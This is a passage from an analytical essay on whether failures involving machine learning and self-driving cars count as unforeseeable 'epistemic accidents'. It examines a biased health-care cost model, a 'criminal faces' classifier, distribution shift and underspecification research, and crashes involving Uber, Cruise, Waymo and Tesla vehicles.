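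Barkett and colleagues make a more direct claim about the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. They identify four mechanisms in Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, and argue that all four now operate at these companies:

| Mechanism | Evidence in AI development |
|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | Companies and countries compete to be first, so people treat safety work as a delay |
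| False assurance from past success | Developers take good benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety |
| Structural secrecy, in which divisions within an organisation keep information from the people who need it | Safety researchers have resigned, saying that products took priority |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Companies write their own safety policies and run many of the tests themselves |

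The conditions they describe are consistent with drift towards disaster, but they acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". A company that rewrites its safety policy, for example, may be lowering its standards or learning from experience. To find out which, they propose looking at what prompts the changes. Companies are probably learning if they mostly change their policies when they get new safety information, and probably drifting if they mostly loosen them when a competitor releases something. Nobody has yet done this analysis systematically.

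Their historical evidence also cannot show how often drift ends in failure. They chose the three accidents because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that these cases show only how drift works. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in five industries. But the review covered studies that had applied the idea of normalised deviance, so it was very likely to find them.

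Barkett and colleagues also concede that, while an engineer can measure the erosion of an O-ring, it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a sign of danger or just how the model works. This resembles Downer's argument about Challenger. They think this uncertainty makes drift more dangerous, because people cannot correct a problem they cannot see. That may be true, but it also makes it harder to call a later failure an ignored warning. The fairest criticism of a developer in that position would be that it knew it understood the model poorly and released it anyway.

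### Excuses and culprits

Critics can reasonably object that Downer's category gives companies an excuse. A company that has saved money on testing would rather call its accident unforeseeable than negligent, and it usually holds most of the evidence about what its staff knew. At Fukushima, the uncertainty about tsunamis was real, but it also suited an operator that did not want to pay for new defences.

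Defenders of the category reply that without it, every investigation becomes a search for a culprit. A bulletin from IChemE, the British-based institution for chemical engineers, warns that investigators often look for people and organisations to blame and then accept them as the causes. Investigators who assume that someone must have made a mistake will nearly always find one, because every large organisation makes mistakes, including those that have no accidents.

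Blaming people can also excuse a technology. In *Disowning Fukushima*, Downer argues that people still trusted nuclear risk assessments after the meltdowns because public accounts of the disaster protected the credibility of the rest of the industry. Benedict (2014) reports in *The myth of absolute safety* that both the official Japanese inquiry and an independent one blamed human failings. If TEPCO and its regulator were unusually careless, people elsewhere can conclude that their own reactors are safe. Acton and Hibbs come close to this conclusion when they write that the accident did not reveal a previously unknown fatal flaw in nuclear power. They may be right, but one operator's carelessness does not show that other operators' assumptions are true.

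Still, the reply goes too far. Investigators can conclude that an organisation should have foreseen an accident without concluding that anyone in it behaved badly. Barkett and colleagues stress that the people who approved Challenger's launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. Kroll and colleagues also want investigators to improve the system rather than mainly blame individuals.

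The risk of excuses is easier to manage if the company has to prove that it had the good grounds that Downer's definition requires.

### Questions for an investigator

An investigator can start by asking whether anyone stated the assumption. Boeing's belief about pilots was part of its safety assessment, so regulators could have asked for evidence. If nobody wrote the assumption down, the investigator has to infer it from what the designers did and what they left out of their tests. The designers may still be at fault, because some unstated assumptions are so basic to a design that its makers should have noticed them.

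The investigator next asks whether contrary evidence was available, and to whom. Kroll and colleagues describe pulse oximeters, which measure the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. Most are far less accurate on darker skin. Researchers had found this error in earlier studies but considered it acceptable, and the US Food and Drug Administration did not issue a formal alert until 2021. Any manufacturer could have read the warning in the published literature. A worry that one employee mentioned at lunch is much weaker evidence that a company should have known. To limit hindsight bias, the investigator should also find out how many similar worries were not followed by a failure.

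Even if there was no contrary evidence, a failure may have been foreseeable if a feasible test would have produced some. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study described by Kroll and colleagues, found that three commercial facial-analysis systems performed far worse on women of colour. The test required suitable photographs and access to the systems, so the companies that made them could have run it before selling them. It would be unreasonable to expect a test that depended on a scientific discovery nobody had yet made.

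Finally, an investigator should ask whether the stakes justified that test. Suppose a test costs $100,000, the assumption has a 1 per cent chance of being false, and a failure would cost $50 million. The expected loss is $500,000, so the test is worth running. If the worst likely failure would cost $1 million, the expected loss is only $10,000 and the developer could reasonably skip the test. But developers have to guess both the probability and the harm, and they have an incentive to guess low. Investigators should therefore look for estimates written before the accident rather than after it.

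The answers can change over time, so each one needs a date. An assumption that was well founded when a product went on sale may be indefensible after two years of complaints. If a company kept no records of what it assumed, tested or heard from users, the investigator may be unable to answer. The accident then remains unclassified, and the company has not shown that it was unforeseeable.

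## Where assumptions enter an AI system

An investigator can look for unstated assumptions in a learned model by following the steps its developers took. Developers usually choose something to predict, label examples, collect training data, test the result, arrange for people to supervise it and leave it running. Each step relies on an assumption. Some of these assumptions held for the American health-care model that used cost as a measure of illness, but others were badly wrong.

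### Choosing patients by cost

The model scored patients for care management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3 per cent, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

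| Step | What developers assume | What happened with the health-care model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | The measured quantity stands for the real goal | Cost was a poor measure of Black patients' needs |
| Labelling | The labels are right | The labels were real costs, and nothing suggests they were wrong |
| Collecting data | The training data resemble the world of use | The same bias appeared in national data |
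| Testing | A good test score predicts good behaviour | The model predicted costs well but underestimated illness |
| Supervising | People will step in as expected | Doctors corrected little of the bias |
| Running | Conditions will stay the same | The study did not examine this |

The hospital wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme. Medical records don't contain this, so health systems assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most, and the model's developers assumed that the sickest would cost the most. The second assumption was false. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients. Earlier research suggests reasons such as poorer access to care and less trust in doctors.

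At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection in which the last patients chosen from each group were equally sick, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The model was being used on patients like those in its training data. Its manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients from across the country and found the same bias. A model can fail badly even on familiar kinds of data if it was trained to predict the wrong target.

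An audit for racial bias might easily have cleared the model, because it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients' costs in the following year averaged $5,147 and white patients' costs $4,995. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used models of this kind, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost. The regulators who assessed Fukushima's flood defences had made a similar mistake when they used models that contained the same earthquake assumptions as the design.

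The hospital also relied on doctors to use their own judgement about the scores, much as Boeing had relied on pilots with MCAS. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 per cent. Obermeyer and colleagues say that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but by their own statistical test the difference between 19.2 and 18.3 per cent could easily be due to chance.

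The study provides no evidence about the last assumption, but conditions could clearly change. If a pandemic made hospitals postpone routine treatment, patients' costs would fall without anyone getting healthier. In *AI Accidents*, a policy brief on how AI systems fail, Arnold and Toner (2021) warn that organisations could still be using models from 2020 decades later, just as airlines and stock exchanges still use COBOL, a programming language from 1960.

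Working with the researchers, the manufacturer kept the same kind of model, data and training process but changed the target to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the measured bias by 84 per cent.

Using cost as the target was understandable, because the programme was partly meant to save money, cost data were easy to get, and hospitals, universities and government agencies all used similar targets. But according to Obermeyer and colleagues, researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients' health spending was lower for the same level of need. Kroll and colleagues use the case as an example of poor risk perception, which seems fair, since the manufacturer could confirm the bias with its own data once somebody asked it to look. The belief that cost measured need was common in the industry, but a feasible test would have shown that it was false,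 so the case doesn't meet the definition of an epistemic accident.

### The "criminal faces" classifier

In November 2016, engineering researchers Wu and Zhang claimed that software could distinguish convicted criminals from other men by their faces with nearly 90 per cent accuracy. They had trained four kinds of classifier on 1,856 photographs of Chinese men. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) includes the original paper and their reply to critics. Nobody appears to have used the result to judge real people, so it led to no accident, but the study shows how an assumption can enter through labels and training data.

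The researchers collected photographs of about 1,100 non-criminals from the web. Many of these photographs had originally appeared on the sites of employers such as estate agents and law firms. Police departments supplied or published the photographs of about 730 criminals. The classifiers could therefore score well by detecting any consistent difference between the two collections.

Wu and Zhang reported that criminals had a more curved upper lip, a smaller angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth, and eyes closer together than non-criminals. *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West's university course Calling Bullshit, suggests that the two groups differed in whether they were smiling. Smiling straightens the upper lip and spreads the corners of the mouth, which would explain the first two findings. In the averaged faces that Wu and Zhang published,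 the criminals also appear to frown and the non-criminals to smile faintly.

Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for obvious expressions such as smiling, but not for subtler ones. Their students and colleagues in China saw no smiles in the published faces, only men who looked more relaxed. They added that the criminals' photographs were ordinary government identity portraits rather than mug shots.

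The claim that the classifier detected smiles is an inference from a few published pictures, though people often retell it as fact. The critics never had the full set of photographs, and a smile doesn't obviously explain the distance between the eyes. Even so, Wu and Zhang conceded that they could not control for the men's social and economic status, and guessed that accuracy would fall if they did. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) similarly attributes the high scores in several such papers, including one that claimed 97 per cent accuracy, to poorly designed experiments in which other differences between the photographs coincided with the labels.

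To check their result, Wu and Zhang labelled the faces at random, retrained the classifiers and found that none could separate the two groups. This is good evidence that the original classifiers had not just memorised the photographs. However, the test could not rule out that they had relied on smiles or social class, because shuffling the labels breaks every link between the labels and the photographs, including the misleading ones.

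The labels were also questionable. A conviction shows that a court found someone guilty, and the case study cites research suggesting that unattractive defendants are more likely to be convicted. A classifier might therefore learn which faces make a conviction more likely. Wu and Zhang later called their decision to treat convictions as the truth "a serious oversight".

Their reply also shows how much a classifier's results can depend on the mix of people it is used on. They calculated that if 0.36 per cent of men in the wider population were criminals, only 4.39 per cent of the men their classifier flagged would be criminals. With the same error rates, about 89 per cent of the men flagged in their own collection would be criminals, because about 39 per cent of the men in it were.

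### Rules that nobody chose

Boeing's engineers could have told an inspector that they expected the tear straps to stop a crack. Wu and Zhang's training program selected the curve of the upper lip without their direction, so they could not have said beforehand that they were relying on it. The resulting rule would work only as long as criminals and other men continued to differ in that way, which nobody had deliberately assumed.

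Assumptions of this kind are hard to find by reading documents, interviewing staff or inspecting the model, where a single rule may depend on thousands of parameters that also do other things. Retraining can change these assumptions without anyone deciding to.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink markings in the photographs. Doctors had drawn these around lesions they thought were cancerous, so using them improved the model's test score. But the markings would be missing if the model were used before a doctor had examined the patient.

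Learned rules can also seem more objective than they are. In their original paper, Wu and Zhang wrote that a computer classifier had "no biases whatsoever" due to experience, race or religion. The health-care model did not use patients' race as an input, yet its scores were biased because the costs already reflected unequal care.

This difference between a model and a fuselage has limits. People chose to take the two sets of photographs from different sources, and they assumed that the sets differed only in whether the men were criminals. Anyone could have written down that assumption and questioned it without looking at the model's parameters. Developers often cannot list what a model has learned, but they can ask which patterns in the data would have been easy to learn.

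It was easier to identify where assumptions enter an AI system when each system did one narrow job. Current language models can answer many everyday questions, discuss causes and effects, and attempt tasks that their developers never listed. Arnold and Toner's 2021 statement that AI systems often lacked "any semblance of common sense" is therefore out of date as a general description. Language models still make mistakes that a sensible person would not, and their wider abilities create more opportunities for false assumptions, because developers can no longer say what kinds of input people will give them.

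### Risk in the test and risk in use

The difference between a model's test and its use can be expressed mathematically. Let P be the distribution from which the developers draw their test examples, in other words the kinds of case that occur and how often each occurs. Let Q be the distribution of cases that the model meets in use. For a model f that receives an input X whose correct answer is Y, the two risks are:

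- Risk on the test distribution: R_P(f) = the average of ℓ(f(X), Y) over cases drawn from P
- Risk on the deployment distribution: R_Q(f) = the average of ℓ(f(X), Y) over cases drawn from Q

The loss ℓ measures how bad an answer is. If it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the risk is the share of cases the model gets wrong. A random test set from P estimates R_P, and a larger one estimates it more precisely. Even a large test set from P does not estimate R_Q unless Q resembles P in the ways that affect the risk.

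A difference between P and Q is called distribution shift. The cases may be new, as when a clinic buys a different camera. The mix of cases may change, as in Wu and Zhang's calculation. Or the correct answer for the same kind of case may change, as when fraudsters start writing messages that used to be typical of honest customers.

Suppose models A and B are both 95 per cent accurate on common cases. On a rare group, A is still 95 per cent accurate, but B is only 40 per cent accurate. The group makes up 1 per cent of a 1,000-item test but 30 per cent of the cases in use.

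| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected test score | 95.0% | (0.99 × 95) + (0.01 × 40) = 94.5% |
| Expected accuracy in use | 95.0% | (0.70 × 95) + (0.30 × 40) = 78.5% |

A score of 95 per cent on 1,000 items has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the test cannot reliably separate the two models. If the models make their mistakes independently, the developers would need about 12,700 items for a gap of this size to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. On the original test, B might easily score higher, and the developers might choose it.

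However, the test contains enough evidence to expose B. It includes ten items from the rare group, and A should get nine or ten of them right, while B should get about four. B would get nine or more right less than once in 500 such tests. A tester who scored those ten items separately would probably notice the problem, but would first have to think of the group. If the test had no such items, the tester would also have to collect more data.

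Shift alone does not hurt model A's performance, because A performs equally well on both groups. Developers who compared only the mix of cases in testing and in use would see the same difference for A and B, so they could not tell which model's performance had dropped.

### Many models with the same score

D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, argue that often nothing in the training process ensures that developers get the model they hoped for. They call a process underspecified if it could produce many models with similarly good test scores. These models may behave differently when the inputs no longer resemble the training data, and developers get one of them more or less by accident.

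Different assumptions can fit the same early data, as a standard model of epidemics shows. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which each infected person infects others and D is the number of days they stay infectious. If β is 0.4 a day and D is 5 days, the growth rate is 0.2 a day. If β is 0.25 and D is 20 days, it is also 0.2. Early case counts would fit both versions equally well, but about 15 per cent of the population would be infected at the peak in the first version and about 48 per cent in the second. More precise counts from the same early weeks would hardly help tell them apart. Epidemiologists use other evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus.

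To find out whether working AI systems have the same problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same kind of model repeatedly, changing only details that should not matter. Usually they changed the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the parameters' starting values. They then gave the models stress tests, which examine behaviour that an ordinary test set does not cover.

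They trained 50 copies of an image classifier in this way. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent on the ordinary test, and their scores typically varied by only about 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers made the images blocky, the variation grew to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test was of little use in predicting its score on the altered images. Larger classifiers that had first been trained on a much bigger collection of images also varied more on stress tests.

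But the average score on the blocky images was 19.7 per cent. All the copies had lost about 56 points, so picking the best one would have recovered only a small part of the loss. Underspecification explains the differences between copies, but most of the failure was common to all of them. Developers who test several copies of a model and keep the best may still have one that fails.

The medical results are closer to real use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera not used in training. The copies' scores varied more with the new camera than on the ordinary test, by more than chance would readily explain. Two copies gave similarly reliable probabilities with the four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed with the fifth.

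Ten copies of a skin-disease model gave weaker evidence. Their accuracy seemed to vary an unusual amount from copy to copy for patients with one of the four skin types analysed, with a p-value of 0.03. A result like that in one of four groups is not very surprising, and D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

The same thing can happen in much simpler models. Neighbouring genetic variants often occur together, so a model that predicts a trait can use either one with almost the same result. The researchers built 1,000 versions of a model that predicted eye pressure from British volunteers' genes, using different variants in each. All did about equally well on other British volunteers. On volunteers classed as non-British, their performance varied far more, and it correlated only very weakly (0.135) with their performance on the British group.

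Language models showed the problem as well. The researchers trained 100 versions of a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do. The versions were based on BERT, which has 340 million parameters. GPT-3 has about 500 times as many, so the results do not show how large the effect is in today's chatbots. Finding out would be expensive, because it would require training a very large model several times.

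Developers who choose a model by its test score assume that models with the same score are interchangeable. They can state this assumption without knowing what the models have learned, and they can test it by checking the models for differences they think of.

### Whether a well-known problem can still cause an epistemic accident

By 2021, distribution shift was familiar enough for Arnold and Toner to explain it to policymakers. They imagined a skin-cancer app that misses cancers on dark skin because its developers trained and tested it mainly on people in northern Europe. Failures of this kind arguably can no longer be epistemic accidents, because Downer excludes disasters that repeat a known mistake.

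In many cases, a company could have foreseen the failure by running a test it had good reason to run. Staff at a clinic that is about to use a new type of camera know what will change, and D'Amour and colleagues needed only 287 photographs to detect a difference between cameras. *Gender Shades* (2018) gave developers of face-analysis systems a similar reason to check how well their systems worked on darker skin.

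But engineers can know that shifts occur without knowing which one will matter. Long before Flight 243, aircraft engineers knew that metal cracks and that laboratories differ from airports, but that general knowledge was not enough for them to foresee that a row of short cracks could keep the tear straps from working. If such knowledge made a failure foreseeable, no accident in a mature field could be epistemic, because every experienced engineer knows that tests leave things out.

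Developers also can't check every possible shift. Suppose a medical image can vary in 20 ways, each with two possibilities, such as a new or old camera and a bright or dim room. That makes 1,048,576 combinations, so a test with one image of each would be about a thousand times as large as the 1,000-item test. Developers have to choose which shifts to test, and they base that choice on experience with earlier models, which may have had different weaknesses.

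D'Amour and colleagues mathematically analysed a simplified neural network and worked out a small shift in the inputs that would roughly triple the error of one copy of the model but barely affect another copy with an equally good test score. Which shift did the harm depended on random choices made in training, so nobody could have predicted it from the design and the data alone. The researchers chose the shift to do damage, and an accidental one would be unlikely to match it so closely. Still, the result shows that a list of the shifts that harmed one copy may be wrong for another.

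General knowledge makes some beliefs unreasonable. A developer who knows about distribution shift has no good grounds for promising that a model with 95 per cent accuracy in the test will be as accurate everywhere. She may still have had no reason to suspect the particular change that caused a failure. An accident can therefore involve two false beliefs, one about that change and one about how far the test result applies. If the accident happened only because she made that promise, it was not an epistemic accident, however obscure the change was.

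Kroll and colleagues warn that designers can easily imagine a smaller range of behaviour than the real system can produce. This is true, but developers cannot work out from it alone what to test. Once a warning is detailed enough to suggest a test that somebody could run, it is useful evidence that a specific failure was foreseeable. The finding that Black patients' care cost less for the same level of need was specific enough, whereas "the data may change" is too vague.

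## Self-driving car crashes and the assumptions behind them

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber had trained the cars' human supervisors to watch for pedestrians crossing away from marked crossings, but it had not designed the software to expect them. Investigators published enough about the crash for outsiders to work out the assumption behind each design choice and ask who had reason to doubt it.

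### Six seconds in Tempe

Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and used the label to assign a likely goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along it. The software then predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions, and changed the car's course if that path crossed the car's own.

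The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence for Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
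| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects with no history. When it kept a label long enough to predict movement, it predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel along its lane, not across it.

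At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and an emergency rule delayed braking for one second so that the software could check for a false alarm and the operator could act. The car did not warn the operator during this delay. The software would then brake hard only if that could fully prevent the collision. Hard braking could not, so the car sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down, looked up about a second before impact. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

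No part of the car had broken, and according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The crash therefore did not involve the coincidence of small faults that Perrow described in normal accidents. The operator's inattention was not a rare coincidence either, because she had looked down at the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving.

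The NTSB report's analysis explains that the software could identify pedestrians away from a crossing, and could predict that they would cross if it tracked them under the same label for long enough. People often retell the case as if the software could not recognise these pedestrians, and one passage in the report encourages that reading. The software did not assign them the goal of crossing, but that goal alone would not have helped Herzberg, because the software never labelled her a pedestrian. Keeping her earlier positions might have helped, because they showed her moving sideways across the road.

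### The assumption behind each choice

Uber explained why it had introduced the one-second pause and why it had switched off Volvo's own emergency brakes. Most of the other assumptions are inferences from how the software worked:

| Design choice | Assumption behind it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians away from crossings have no goal of crossing | The software will track them long enough to see where they are going | Operators met people crossing in such places |
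| A new label discards earlier positions | Labels will seldom change while an object is approaching | Recordings of earlier drives could show how often labels changed |
| An "other" object stands still | Something the software cannot identify will stay where it is | Unidentified objects can move |
| The car waits one second in an emergency | The alarm is often false, and the operator will handle a real one | The car did not tell the operator about the emergency |
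| The car does not brake hard if a crash is unavoidable | The operator will brake | Uber had caught operators using phones |
| Volvo's emergency brakes are off | Uber's software and the operator are enough | Uber knew its software was still unreliable |
| One operator replaces two | One person can watch the road and record events on a tablet | The second operator had also watched the software |

Uber had good evidence that operators did not always watch the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone ban, even though managers checked the recordings infrequently and usually only after someone had reported a problem. In the autumn of 2017, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

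The one-second pause is easier to defend. The NTSB accepts that briefly delaying braking may be technically reasonable in an experimental car, because false alarms are common and sudden braking can be dangerous. According to news reports based on company sources, Uber restricted emergency braking after setting a new target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride. If those reports are right, the company was also trading safety for comfort.

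However, the pause probably made less difference than a second rule, which limited how quickly the car could apply its brakes. Its deceleration could increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed more than a second to reach the maximum of 7. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the emergency began. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph if it had braked at once under this limit. After the crash, Uber raised the limit from 5 to 20, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 mph.

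Slowing down earlier would have helped much more. Police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk another 2.1 feet to get clear of the car, which takes about half a second. She would have had that time if the car had averaged about 4 mph slower over the last five seconds. The software did not slow the car when an object's label kept changing, although a human driver who could not make out what was in the road might well have slowed down.

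Volvo simulated how its own emergency brakes would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre, Thatcham Research, got similar results with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

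Uber and Volvo did not run the two systems together because the systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Engineers had solved both problems by the time testing resumed nine months later.

### Was it an epistemic accident?

Several of these assumptions were false and contributed to Herzberg's death, but the crash was an epistemic accident only if there were also good grounds for them. The grounds for believing that the software could manage without expecting people to cross mid-road were very weak. Uber trained its operators with motorised dummies that simulated such pedestrians. The NTSB writes in one place that operators encountered such pedestrians "routinely" and in another "occasionally", but even occasional encounters showed that the hazard was real. By the time of the crash, the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

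After the crash, Uber ran the recorded data through the software it had developed by September 2018. In the simulation, it recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber had already identified the hazard before the crash and relied on the operators to deal with it. The quick repair alone would not prove that engineers should have foreseen the fault, since many faults are easy to fix once found.

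The rule about discarding earlier positions is the mistake most likely to have been well founded. An engineer could sensibly have reasoned that if the software labels something a car and then a bicycle, the earlier measurements may belong to a different object. The engineers also may not have considered that someone walking beside a bicycle combines two categories. But they didn't need to know about Herzberg in advance to search their recordings for objects whose labels changed repeatedly. The search would have taken little effort, and a competent engineer had reason to try it because path prediction depended so heavily on the labels.

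The crash was a failure of foresight rather than an epistemic accident. The rule may look worse in hindsight, and Uber could fairly say that it was testing the car to find such mistakes. But this defence means that Uber never believed its software was safe by itself. It therefore needed good grounds for believing that the operator would catch the software's mistakes, and the phone violations had already undermined that belief.

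### Macrae's five domains

In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) looked for the wider causes of the crash. He analysed 48 documents: 18 from the NTSB investigation, seven from Uber and 23 from the press. He labelled each relevant factor, grouped similar ones and compared the groups with existing theories of accidents. This produced five domains of risk.

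Structural risks come from how the parts of a system affect each other. In Tempe, changes in the label removed the predicted path and delayed the car's response. Organisational risks come from how people arrange and supervise the work, and Uber had no dedicated safety manager for its tests. Technological risks come from the limits of the machine, such as its restricted braking. Cultural risks come from shared values and habits. Uber's managers reportedly wanted as many self-driven miles as possible and feared that the company would not survive if a competitor developed self-driving cars first.

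The remaining domain, epistemic risk, concerns how people build knowledge of a system and what they fail to learn. Macrae puts five patterns under it:

- Testing produced surprises faster than staff could review them. One car reportedly drove onto the pavement, and nobody reviewed the incident for several days.
- Developers made too little use of what operators saw on the road.
- The company did not act on its experience of people crossing away from crossings.
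- Engineers made little use of simulation.
- Staff were reluctant to collect or share information that might make the cars look unsafe.

Macrae cites Downer's 2011 article and 2019 chapter for the idea that systems can fail surprisingly because a scientific theory or technical model is wrong or missing. He contrasts this with more local gaps, in which people in a particular workplace have an incomplete picture, citing Turner among others. All five of his patterns at Uber are local, involving knowledge that someone in the company already had or could have obtained with ordinary effort. So although Macrae uses the word "epistemic", his evidence counts against calling the Tempe crash an epistemic accident.

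His framework is useful as a list of places to look, but it comes from one crash, and he calls it provisional. Companies with no fatal crashes may also have had delayed reviews and commercial pressure, so comparing Uber with them is more informative. Other developers reportedly regarded it as standard practice to let staff halt testing if they thought the cars were unsafe, but Uber's staff could not do this.

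### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Smart Cities Dive reports that the taxi struck her at 18.6 mph. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that the car was pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition", a state in which a car with a problem poses as little danger as possible. After scraping a parked van, for example, a driverless car is usually safer at the roadside than in traffic.

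Cruise hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical cause. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated its own position. As a result, it carried on instead of making an emergency stop. The rule for pulling over thus assumed that the car would correctly identify what it had hit and where that person or object now was.

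Cruise had somewhat more reason than Uber to be surprised. When it recalled 950 cars the following month, it estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary road testing could easily miss a crash that rare. But people already knew that a vehicle can trap someone underneath, and a human driver who has just hit a pedestrian should not move off before finding out where that person is. Cruise could have tested the rule on a closed track with a dummy. It could also have programmed the car to stay where it was if its sensors lost track of a pedestrian at the moment of a collision.

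The public evidence does not show whether Cruise had considered such a test. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) says that much of Exponent's analysis is redacted and that the firm is known for working with defendants. Cruise has not shown that it had good grounds for its assumption, so the crash may have been an epistemic accident, but this has not been established.

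Officials also had trouble learning about the assumption. A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) submitted to a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met with officials the next day. Employees intended to show officials a video of the whole accident but did not mention the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video clearly. An official who believed that only the first driver had caused the injuries would have had no reason to ask whether other driverless cars might pull over the same way.

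### When the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 customers, and traffic lights failed across much of the city. Driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo published an explanation three days later. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they had passed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the power cut. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and so many requests arrived at once that some cars waited too long for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and now planned to adapt them to a larger fleet.

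Unlike Uber's engineers, who had not prepared their software for people crossing mid-road, Waymo's had therefore prepared theirs for dark traffic lights. But they wrongly assumed that the remote staff could answer all the requests in time. That assumption can hold on every ordinary day and still fail when one event affects the whole fleet. Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of help an hour, at unrelated times. On average, about 17 need help at once, so 40 staff will almost always be enough. If a power cut means that 500 cars need help in the same minute, the last ones will wait more than 12 minutes. The aviation industry had made a similar mistake about the engines of the Boeing 747 that flew through volcanic ash.

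Waymo's engineers had little reason to think that requests would always be independent. San Francisco is prone to earthquakes, which can cut power across the whole city. In August 2023, several Cruise cars had also blocked a street there at the same time, which Cruise blamed on a mobile network overloaded by a music festival. Waymo could have simulated a few hundred simultaneous requests, so its failure does not meet the definition of an epistemic accident either.

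### Failures that happened again

In May 2016, Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla hit a white truck crossing the road. Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, was on but failed to detect the truck. Stilgoe argues in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* that accidents expose the assumptions in a technology, but that society learns less from them if companies treat the lessons as private. Macrae notes that in 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under the side of a truck. Even if Tesla had good grounds for its assumptions in 2016, by 2019 it had reason to expect this kind of crash.

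A later case involved an assumption that a repair had worked. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses that had stopped to pick up or drop off children. Waymo updated its software in November, but the district said the violations continued. The company recalled about 3,000 cars in December to correct the software, and the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. The hazard was already known from the district's reports, but Waymo still had to show that its repair worked on real buses, with their different lights and positions in the road, not just in its own tests.

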